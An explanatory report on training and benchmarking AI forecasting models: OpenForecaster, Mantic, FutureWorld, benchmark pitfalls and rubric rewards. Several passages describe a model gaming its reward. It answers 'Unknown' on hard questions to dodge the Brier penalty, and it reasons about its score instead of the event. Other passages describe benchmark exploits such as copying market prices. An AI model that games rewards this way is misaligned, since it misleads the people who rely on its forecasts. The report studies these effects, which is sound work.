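On hard questions, p² is small. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence always earns 0. Guessing is worse than "Unknown" whenever q is more than twice p, so a model that claims 25% confidence when its real chance is 10% would score higher by answering "Unknown". When the group trained with this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions.

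Their solution was to add one point for a right answer. The table shows what an honest guess then earns on average.

| True chance of being right | "Unknown" | Guess, Brier reward | Guess, Brier reward plus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

The extra point for a correct answer doesn't depend on q, so the honest probability is still the best one to state, but a hard question is now worth attempting. The combined reward also gives GRPO a stronger signal. If four rollouts each state 10% and one of them is right, the Brier reward puts that rollout 0.15 above the group's average, and the combined reward puts it 0.90 above. OpenForecaster's training, like that of Turtel and colleagues, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the update uses this difference directly.

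With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Accuracy was higher than with the Brier reward alone, and the Brier score was just as good. The group also tried rewarding accuracy alone, which doesn't depend on q. The model's Brier score then ended below zero, worse than if it had stated zero confidence every time.

Some of the model's reasoning was about its score instead of the event. When asked which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm would hit, the partly trained model wrote that a high probability scores better if the answer is right and a low one scores better if it is wrong. It then gave the correct answer, Victoria, a probability of 60%. At a later stage of training, it wrote the same thing but gave 60% to Queensland.

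### Results on three sets of forecasting questions

For the main test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 1,000 questions from five news outlets not used for training. The group kept those that a model with web search could answer and that resolved from May to August 2025, then removed poor questions by hand. OpenForecaster answered 33% of the remaining 302 correctly, with a standard error of almost three percentage points because the set is so small.

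| Test | Questions | How OpenForecaster compared |
|---|---|---|
| News questions, May to August 2025 | 302 | Better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b; more accurate than Qwen3-235B, slightly less accurate than other large models |
| FutureX, July to August 2025 | 86 | Highest accuracy by a large margin; Brier score close to the best |
| Metaculus, May to November 2025 | 449 | Better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick; clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b |

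The group took the English yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark. With 86 questions, the standard error of one model's accuracy is about five points, so the exact size of the lead means little. gpt-oss-120b did best on the Metaculus test, which has more questions than the other two tests combined. The group compared OpenForecaster only with models whose knowledge cutoffs fall before May 2025, and all of these models are now old.

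It is still an achievement for an 8-billion-parameter model to compete with models more than ten times its size, and the training also worked on other model families. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25 percentage points of accuracy and overtook Qwen3-235B. It had not been trained with reinforcement learning before and started from a low score, so part of that gain probably came from learning to use the articles and to reason before answering. Its scores kept rising with more training data, up to the full data set, so the supply of good questions may limit further gains.

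The gains varied by subject. On the Guardian questions, accuracy for world news rose from 21.7% to 33.3%, but that is about two more correct answers out of 20. Accuracy didn't improve on the 67 questions about sport and football.

### Fewer contradictions, by disputed amounts

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2028, so for long-range questions the group tested whether the model's forecasts contradict each other, using checks by Daniel Paleka and colleagues. For example, the probabilities of an event and of its opposite should add up to 100%, and if one event implies another, the implied event should be at least as likely. One measure of the contradictions, arbitrage, is based on how much a bettor could win for certain by exploiting them. The other, called frequentist, treats them as errors by a noisy forecaster.

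In their paper, Chandak and colleagues report that training reduced consistency violations by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one. Their post on *OpenForecaster* gives only 15% and 4%. The two accounts differ most on one of the simplest checks, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite. On the arbitrage measure, violations of this check fell by 32% in the paper but rose by 46% in the post. Consistency improved overall in both accounts, but the post's figures would make the gain minor.

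Consistency is also easier to achieve than accuracy. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would always give consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite.

### Calibration on exams and a factual quiz

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster, without any news articles, on three standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions that models often get wrong), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects). OpenForecaster was better calibrated than the original Qwen3-8B on all three. They show this in a chart and do not state the size of the gain when discussing it.

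Chandak and colleagues claim that calibration improved, but they do not claim in the abstract or results section that accuracy rose. An appendix chart covers accuracy on general benchmarks. The summary of *Curating the Future* also mentions only calibration. In an earlier abstract for the NeurIPS conference, Chandak and colleagues wrote that the training reduced hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, on SimpleQA. This is also not a claim that the model knows more or reasons better.

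Better calibration alone can raise the score a lot. Suppose a model answers 1,000 quiz questions, gets 100 right and gives 60% confidence every time. Its calibration error is 50 points, and its average score under the rule above is −0.24. If training lowers its confidence to 10% on every question, the calibration error disappears and the score rises to 0.01, though the model still gets the same 100 questions right.

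Something similar happened on one of the Guardian questions, which asks where drivers in Northern Ireland apply for a replacement licence. The answer is the DVA, the region's own agency. The model named the DVLA, the equivalent agency in Great Britain, both before and after training, but its confidence fell from 70% to 20%, so its score improved from −0.49 to −0.04. This question asks about an existing fact with a future date attached, so it is much closer to SimpleQA than to a forecast. If OpenForesight has many questions like it, the model needs to generalize only a little from its training data to improve on SimpleQA.

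Chandak and colleagues propose replacing low-confidence answers with "I do not know". This works only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The quiz-taker who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate their 100 right answers from their 900 wrong ones. The fall in hallucinations on SimpleQA suggests that OpenForecaster can distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones. It could also mean that the model declines to answer more often, as the Brier reward taught it to do on hard forecasting questions.

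Calibration improved on both SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, which is better evidence that something useful carried over. Small models get few SimpleQA questions right and far more of the MMLU-Pro ones, so lowering confidence by the same amount everywhere could easily have made calibration worse on MMLU-Pro. The simplest explanation is that OpenForecaster's confidence now depends more on the question, though a general cut could also have helped if the model had been overconfident on every benchmark.

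### Ordinary questions give the same kind of gain

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to be calibrated on short-answer questions from domains other than forecasting. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a wrong answer the same reward whether the model was certain or guessing. Guessing therefore carries no penalty and sometimes earns a reward, and in their experiments this kind of training made calibration worse. In their method, the model reasons, answers and then states a numerical confidence, and the reward depends on both the answer and the confidence. Calibration improved on the kinds of task used in training and on others, and accuracy stayed strong. The method also did better than training a separate classifier to assign confidence scores afterwards.

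Their reward is one point for a right answer, minus the ordinary Brier score of the stated confidence q. This gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the formula Chandak and colleagues use. OpenForecaster's final reward is the same formula plus one more point for a right answer.

A model can therefore gain calibration that carries over to new subjects without training on forecasting questions. It needs questions with checkable answers and a reward that depends on its stated confidence. OpenForecaster's results on the three benchmarks fit this simpler explanation, so they are weak evidence that predicting events teaches a model something that answering quiz questions does not.

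Forecasting questions might still teach calibration better than ordinary questions. The model cannot have memorised the answers, and many events are 30% or 60% likely, so it gets practice across the whole range of probabilities. To test this, researchers could train two copies of Qwen3-8B with the same reward, one on OpenForesight and one on an equal number of ordinary questions, and compare them on the same benchmarks. Until someone does, the gain is best attributed mainly to the reward.

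Some of the gain may also come from correcting overconfidence that Qwen3-8B acquired in earlier training. Damani and colleagues found that right-or-wrong rewards, the usual way to train reasoning models, damage calibration. If Qwen3-8B's earlier training had this effect, any later training that penalised false confidence could have reversed it. That would help the model on exams as well as on forecasts, without changing how it reasons about events.

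### No improvement on yes-or-no questions

The training carried over less well to another kind of forecasting question. The group trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, one on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold (another prediction market), one on 20,000 open-ended questions from Forbes articles, and one on 10,000 of each. They tested each model on the open-ended Guardian questions, using their own version of the Brier score, and on yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025.

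| Training questions | Open-ended score (higher is better) | Metaculus yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting point |
| 20,000 yes-or-no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 20,000 open-ended | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training only on open-ended questions also raised accuracy on the open-ended test, from 19.3% to 22.4%, but did not improve results on yes-or-no questions. Chandak and colleagues write that a model needs yes-or-no training questions to "retain" its performance on them, which suggests that the model may have got worse at them. They therefore added 2,000 Metaculus questions to OpenForecaster's final training set. Because OpenForecaster was trained on this mixture, its results on the 449 Metaculus test questions are not evidence that open-ended training carries over to yes-or-no questions.

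Open-ended and yes-or-no questions both require a forecaster to read the news and judge what is likely. If open-ended training had improved that judgement in general, yes-or-no forecasts should have improved too. One possible reason they didn't is that in open-ended training the model states how confident it is in an answer it has just produced, whereas on Metaculus it has to judge whether an event someone else has chosen will happen.

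SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, as the group used them, require an answer and the model's confidence in it, so in that respect they resemble OpenForesight more than a Metaculus question does. The model may have learned to judge its own answers better, which would help on a chemistry exam but help little in predicting whether a ceasefire will hold until June. Running the same three benchmarks on the model trained only on yes-or-no questions would help show whether this is right. If its calibration improved there too, the form of the answer could not be the explanation.

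## Mantic and the forecasting benchmarks: trained forecasters against general models

Lightning Rod Labs and the OpenForecaster group mostly trained models that began as weak forecasters and compared them with commercial models that are now old. Mantic, a London start-up that sells AI forecasts, started with a stronger system. That system used commercial language models that Mantic had not fine-tuned, and it beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems.

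Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison of Mantic then tested whether a model trained to forecast would do better. They published the results in March 2026 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the training service Mantic used, and has since invested in Mantic, according to Inc. Russia.

They trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?". Mantic's search agents researched each question once, before training began, and the prompt included a summary of their findings, so the model learned to weigh evidence but not to search for it. Mantic lists letting the model search during training as a next step, which other groups have already tried. The reward was the Brier score, with eight rollouts per question and no division by the standard deviation. Training was less stable with the logarithmic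 score, perhaps because it has no lower limit.

### From scenarios to a probability

The model predicts when the event will next happen instead of stating a probability directly. It uses a mixture model, which is a weighted combination of several probability curves. Mantic prompts it to use each curve for a different scenario.

Suppose a question asks whether one country will attack another within 90 days. The model might give a 30% weight to a scenario in which preparations lead to a strike after 60 days on average, and 70% to one in which tension continues and the average wait is 1,500 days. With the simplest kind of waiting-time curve, the exponential, this gives:

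| Scenario | Weight | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations lead to a strike | 30% | 39% | 78% |
| Tension continues | 70% | 2% | 6% |
| Combined | 100% | 13% | 27% |

The system reads the answer, 27%, off the combined curve at the deadline. One advantage of using a curve is that the model's forecast for a later deadline can never be lower than its forecast for an earlier one. However, the reward depends only on the curve's height at the deadline, so two curves that both give 27% at 90 days get the same reward, even if one is absurd for every other date.

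### Seven points with research, three without

Mantic tested the model on yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems held in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 50% forecast scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. The last column below converts each average score back into a probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened.

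| Forecaster | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0 | 50% |
| 18.8% on every question, the share of Yes answers in the previous tournament | 22.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 | 69% |

Before training, gpt-oss-120b scored below every frontier model in the comparison. After training, it scored slightly above the best of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but the gap is so small that it suggests a tie more than a lead.

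A few overconfident misses can account for much of a gap on this scale. Giving 1% to an event that happens scores −564, while giving it 10% scores −232. Raising two such forecasts in every hundred from 1% to 10% would add 6.6 points to the average, almost the whole gain from training. Mantic did not report how much of the gain came from fewer overconfident misses and how much from better telling likely events from unlikely ones.

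Mantic also trained the model without the research summaries and the mixture-model tools. Training raised that version's score by only 3 points, leaving it below the untrained model that had both. Research and tools together therefore helped more than training did. Because Mantic removed both at once, it is unclear which of them made training more effective.

One weakness is that the training questions cover August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament. Turtel and colleagues avoided this overlap by dating every test forecast after their last training question had resolved. Mantic's test questions were new to the model, but a training question from the autumn about whether a minister will resign reveals who held the office in the summer. However, the model without research improved less than the model with research, although it had the most to gain from remembered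 facts. This suggests that such leaks were not the main source of the gain.

### Why the trained model earned 40% of the ensemble

An ensemble combines forecasts from several models. Mantic searched for the best ensemble of five forecasts and arrived at two from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. When Mantic removed each model in turn and found the best combination of the rest, performance fell most without Grok 4 and second most without the trained model.

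A model earns a place in an ensemble by being accurate and by disagreeing with the others. For two forecasts f and g and an outcome o,

((f + g)/2 − o)² = ½(f − o)² + ½(g − o)² − ¼(f − g)².

Averaging two forecasts gives a Brier score that is better than the mean of their separate scores by a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. If two equally accurate models typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging them improves the score by 0.01. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make similar forecasts, so combining them improves the score little.

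The disagreement cannot be just noise, since a noisy copy of Gemini 3 Pro would score worse than Gemini 3 Pro. The trained model must be right on some questions where Gemini is wrong. It may differ because it learned from outcomes and not from another model's opinions, so nothing pulled it towards the consensus. Or gpt-oss-120b may already have disagreed with the others before training. Comparing its forecasts from before and after training with Gemini's would help to settle this. Mantic also appears to have chosen the weights using the same questions it scored them on, which inflates the exact figure. It had not used this ensemble in a live tournament when Metaculus reviewed the evidence in the spring.

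None of this shows a gain in general ability. A model can get a large weight because it has a different tendency, such as favoring the status quo more, without knowing more or reasoning better. Mantic reported only forecasting scores, so it is unknown whether its training run made gpt-oss-120b better or worse at anything else.

### How the benchmarks get and score their questions

Mantic's test was a backtest. The main public benchmarks instead collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

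ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has 500 questions in each round. Half come from forecasting platforms such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Programs generate the other half from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia data. The score adjusts each forecast's squared error for the difficulty of the question and converts the result to an index. According to Epoch AI, 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

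FutureX, which supplied 86 of OpenForecaster's test questions, automatically collects new questions from websites and later looks up the answers. Prophet Arena, which a University of Chicago laboratory built with Kalshi, lets models search the news and grades them on calibration and on the profit their forecasts would make. An early summary in the ML Safety Newsletter reported that most models did better than the average Kalshi trader on both measures but worse than the best people.

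A live benchmark asks about events that haven't happened yet, but its past questions can be used for training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Forecasting with RL*, a tutorial for its training service, uses 1,024 questions from Prophet Arena. After training, the Brier score (1 minus the tutorial's reward) fell from 0.200 to 0.171 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.205 to 0.153 for GLM-5.3, a strong current open model. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions and came later. Nobody has verified Qwen3.8's knowledge cutoff, so the models may already have known some answers.

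Metaculus launched a benchmark called FutureEval in February 2026. It has three parts (Metaculus, 2026): a leaderboard of general models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and a comparison with the public and with selected professional forecasters, called Pros. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The comparison uses a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, this is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave about 57%.

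### What a good score can hide

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong with both backtests and live tests. Shashwat Goel also worked on OpenForecaster.

In a backtest, the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, because a Yes could not have arrived before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way. Questions written from later news are also biased, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On the yes-or-no questions in one such set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

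Date-limited searches also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although the date became associated with US politics only in 2021. Stated knowledge cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, but when told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a Biden–Xi meeting on 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

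Live tests avoid these leaks but have other problems:

- **Copying.** A model that can see a prediction market's price can repeat it and match the crowd without forecasting anything.
- **Gambling.** Suppose every question in a contest depends on one election with even odds. Saying 50% throughout earns a Brier score of 0.25. Betting everything on one party earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which is twice as bad on average but gives an even chance of winning the contest.
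- **Narrow subjects.** In one count of ForecastBench's questions, 3,220 of 6,402 came from a single database of armed conflicts.
- **Misleading measures.** Calibration can favour a vague forecaster over a better-informed one, as it did in the example of ten questions at 70%.

Average scores also hide skill at rare events. If a benchmark has 50 questions about events with an even chance of happening and 50 about events with a 5% chance, predicting the rare events perfectly instead of always forecasting 5% lowers the average Brier score by about 0.024. Lowering the score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers the average by 0.05. Such a benchmark will favour the model that is better at toss-ups, even if a decision-maker cares most about the rare events.

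The main difficulty in training is that the model learns what happened as well as how to forecast. After training on events from January, it forecasts February with knowledge of January. Turtel and colleagues put the questions in date order so that the model doesn't learn about later events first. Paleka and colleagues point out that this ordering only teaches forecasting over short periods. They also see little evidence that a good score on these benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general, which is a much smaller step than carrying over to planning or science.

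### Where the best systems stand

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which the institute says no AI system had done before. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

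The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these forecasts are old and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but it is right about the date, and the institute has promised a new human round for autumn 2026.

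ForecastBench also has the copying problem, because it shows forecasters a market price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged.

| Forecaster | Index on questions from forecasting platforms |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
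| General models without the price | 51.5 |
| General models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The general models in this table are ForecastBench's own baselines, which get no news, and without the market price they barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters did when each was tested alone. This makes Cassi's position more impressive than the rest of the leaderboard. It also means that most ForecastBench scores measure how well a system uses the market price more than how well it forecasts events itself.

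The gap narrowed similarly in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. A team of the best bots scored −1.25 against a team of ten Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the spring 2026 tournament.

AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Mantic came second, but the reports do not establish whether its entry included a model trained on outcomes, so the result can't be counted as a success for forecasting training.

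The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its questions resolve within about four months. It also ranks hundreds of entrants on correlated questions, which rewards risky forecasts. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, another AI forecasting company, calls recent tournament wins closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

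The questions in these contests are mostly about what will happen, not what would happen if someone acted differently. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blogger Scott Alexander, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that about a year earlier they had found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They think AI systems have improved since then but still trail the best superforecasters. Conditional questions are closer to a test of a world model than the usual ones, so parity on ForecastBench does not imply parity on them.

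### General models did most of the work

The leading systems usually pair a frontier model with a scaffold, a program that directs the model's research and combines its answers. Metaculus gives many general models the same simple prompt and some news, which shows most clearly how much the model itself contributes. With this setup, OpenAI's o1 finished first among all bots in early 2025, and o3 finished second in the next tournament.

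Scaffolds have mattered more since most developers moved to frontier models. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's 65 simple bots reached the top ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that the five best scaffolds in autumn 2025 added 5 to 11 points per question over the same kind of model without one. Frontier models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the paper equates a good scaffold with about nine months of general progress. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

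Training on outcomes has contributed less. The same synthesis concludes that fine-tuned open models have at best matched frontier models. That is a gain for gpt-oss-120b, but a company could have had the same accuracy by paying for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer with access to a frontier model's weights could test how much outcome training would improve it, but none has published the result. Developers also rarely disclose everything they train on, so some "general" models may have been trained on forecasting. Google DeepMind and xAI both enter their own systems in ForecastBench.

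The evidence so far mostly shows that general ability improves forecasting. Better language models read more accurately and reason for longer, and their forecasts improve without training that uses event outcomes as a reward. This does not rule out that training models to forecast also improves their general ability.

### More capable models, worse distributions

General ability does not help with every kind of forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute compared models' forecasts with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks.

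The researchers built a benchmark from FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which players build rival empires. They had computer players play the games, paused each one, and described its state in words. They then asked language models to predict what would happen later, for example whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. The models could not have read the outcomes anywhere. For the same reason, such games could supply plenty of training questions.

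The researchers paired each yes-or-no question with one that asked for the quantity itself. The model answered with five points on its probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The researchers scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. They ran the same test on epidemics simulated with a standard mathematical model and on measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. In the table, a positive rank correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

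| Forecast | Score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Games, yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Games, distributions, nearest date | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Games, distributions, furthest date | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | CRPS | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Steady growth followed by a crash | CRPS | +0.61 |

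The figure of +0.45 directly measures the link between general capability and forecasting across 27 models. The link is moderate, and the estimate is imprecise because there are so few models. It also doesn't show what causes the link, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training all at once.

The reversal appears where growth speeds up and a crash may follow. More capable models detected the acceleration and raised the top of their forecast range to match, while the bottom barely moved. When cases peaked and fell, the top of the range was far too high. The same kind of crash did not cause this problem when growth had been steady.

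A single threshold hides this. Suppose that cases turn out to be 800 and the yes-or-no question was whether they would exceed 1,000.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% on 800 cases, 40% on 2,000 | 70% on 800 cases, 30% on 10,000 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| CRPS | 0.4² × 1,200 = 192 | 0.3² × 9,200 = 828 |

Lower is better for both scores. B scores better on the yes-or-no question, which treats 2,000 and 10,000 as the same answer, but much worse on CRPS, which also counts how far the wrong part of the forecast is from the truth. That distance matters to a hospital planning beds, so A would be more useful to it.

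The intervals for the games (−0.72 to −0.02) and for measles at 20 weeks (−0.69 to −0.03) only just exclude zero. The measles test gave the models only numbers. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the series tracked a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models they could compare. Naming the country and start date turned the result for COVID-19 positive. Forecasters normally know what they are forecasting, so the failure may be less common in practice than one would expect from the raw correlations.

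For hyperinflation, though, the extra information made no difference. When asked directly, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting prices in Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Knowing how such episodes end did not reliably change the forecast, which is a reason not to infer a usable world model from what a language model can recall.

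Merrill and colleagues did not test a model trained on resolved questions, so it is unknown whether such training would reduce the overshoot or make it worse. The training runs described so far could not have corrected it directly, because none of their rewards depended on how far the top of a range lay from the truth. Lightning Rod Labs and Mantic rewarded yes-or-no forecasts, and the OpenForecaster group discarded questions with numeric answers. Mantic has begun training on numerical questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to add questions about whole distributions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

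## FutureWorld: learning from the next day's outcomes, and the supply of questions

*FutureWorld*, which researchers at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing and several Chinese universities published in April 2026, trains a model on events that have not happened yet, whereas Lightning Rod Labs, the OpenForecaster group and Mantic all used past events and previously collected news. The model searches the web itself, makes its forecasts in the evening and learns from the outcomes the next evening. Outcomes cannot leak into the forecasts because they do not exist yet. However, the developers must wait for every reward, which limits both the number of questions and the kind of question a model can learn from.

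### One daily cycle

The system runs on a fixed schedule:

1. A program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and fits them into yes-or-no templates. One question asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F.
2. A language model removes questions that nobody could settle from public evidence, that concern nothing important or that are unsafe to publish. Over seven counts, an average of 2,047 questions a day remained.
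3. A sampling step cuts these to 500, evening out the subjects and dropping questions that closely resemble each other.
4. At 20:00 the model makes four attempts at each question. It must run at least one Google search before it states a probability. The system stores the whole attempt.
5. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and gives each stored attempt its reward, the Brier score with its sign flipped. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.
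6. GRPO updates the model. The update covers the text that the model wrote, including its search queries, and skips the text that the search engine returned.

New questions go out half an hour before the previous day's outcomes come in, so each attempt comes from a version of the model one update older than the version it is used to train. GRPO relies on attempts being roughly what the current model would produce. One small update makes little difference, but an attempt stored for a year while the model kept training could be very different from anything the current model would write.

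Even one-day questions often resolve late. Over five days, the system found no outcome at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65% of questions. Waiting one more evening would have cut this to 20%, but the researchers discarded the unresolved questions instead. Government statistics often come out late, and organisers postpone events, so the remaining questions probably over-represent subjects with quick, regular results.

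### Eight days of training

The group trained three small open models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using only two graphics processors. If questions were discarded at the average rate, each model learned from about 2,600 resolved questions in eight days, compared with about 10,000 in Mantic's run.

The researchers saved each model after every day and tested all the saved versions on the same later batch of questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and the Brier score and calibration error fell. The models did better in most subjects after training. *FutureWorld* charts these results with 95% bootstrap bands, which show how much a score could change with a different sample of questions. The text gives no figure for the gain. If the test had the usual 320 or so resolved questions, the standard error on one model's accuracy would be nearly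 three points. All the questions come from one day, so a heatwave or a market fall could affect many of them at once.

Part of the gain may come from learning to lower forecasts on questions that usually resolve No, which a small model could do in a few days without getting any better at reading the news. Suppose ten questions each name a different temperature range for the same city, so exactly one resolves Yes. A model that forecasts 50% for all ten gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that forecasts 10% for all ten gets 0.09, is perfectly calibrated and is scored as 90% accurate, since any forecast below 50% counts as a No. The later versions had also been trained on the past week's outcomes, and the original models had not.

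The training algorithm, GRPO, may also distort the forecasts. According to an earlier version of the paper, it normalises rewards within each group of four attempts. If that includes the usual division by the standard deviation, training has the flaw Bereket and Leskovec identified, which pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. The falling calibration error does not rule this out, because a short run on badly calibrated models can improve calibration before this effect makes it worse.

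In a separate test, the group trained Qwen2.5-3B for four days with different numbers of daily questions. More questions generally gave better results.

### From yes-or-no questions to other kinds

*FutureWorld* also includes a small daily benchmark with up to 50 questions of four kinds:

| Kind of question | Most per day | Frontier agents' average scores, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 5 | 64 to 81 |
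| Three or four options | 10 | 37 to 47 |
| Five to 26 options | 15 | 3 to 21 |
| A number | 20 | 5 to 19 |

The scores cover six general models with web search, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, over four days.

The researchers tested their own three models on this benchmark on a single day, before and after training. Most improved substantially, and the researchers concluded that the training "generalizes beyond the training question format". The evidence for that is weak. The researchers had GPT-5.5 pick relatively easy questions, because the trained and untrained models both did badly on hard ones. The overall score weights the four kinds of question equally, and there are at most five two-option questions a day, so getting one of them right or wrong changes the overall score by at least five points.

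The starting scores are another problem. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0 before training because most of its answers did not follow the required format. Training heavily penalises badly formatted answers, so it would teach a model to follow format instructions, which alone could raise its score from 0 without improving its forecasting.

Another doubt is that gains on some numeric questions could come from better searching rather than better forecasting, and the scores do not separate the two. The score is 1 for an exact answer and falls to 0 when the error reaches three times the standard deviation of the last eight values. For a quantity that moves up and down at random, repeating the previous day's value would earn nearly 90 out of 100 on average, but the frontier agents scored between 5 and 19. One sample question asks for the price of a particular type of Chinese hog, and an agent may fail to find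 the latest price.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead of waiting

The start-up UniPat AI also trains on events that have not happened yet, but it gives the reward immediately, without waiting for the outcome. In its press release for the EchoZ model, UniPat AI (2026) objects to learning from outcomes because lucky guesses earn rewards and good analysis goes unrewarded when something improbable happens. It instead scores the model's reasoning against a rubric, or list of criteria. The politics rubric has 20 criteria, including whether the model treats the absence of news as evidence and whether it separates what politicians post from what they do.

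UniPat AI used a search program to choose the criteria. According to *Echo*, an article from the AI news outlet Machine Heart, language models propose rubrics, the program ranks forecasting models by their rubric scores, and the search keeps refining the rubrics to match the ranking by real outcomes as closely as possible. Outcomes therefore still shape the reward, but once for each subject instead of once for each question, and training doesn't have to wait for them.

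The search could find a match by luck. UniPat AI's leaderboard compares 12 models. If the search works with that few, about one useless rubric in 20 would look promising because its ranking happens to reach a rank correlation of 0.5 with the true order. The company reports that EchoZ leads its leaderboard with an Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons) of 1034.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1032.2. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point gap means winning 50.3% of comparisons.

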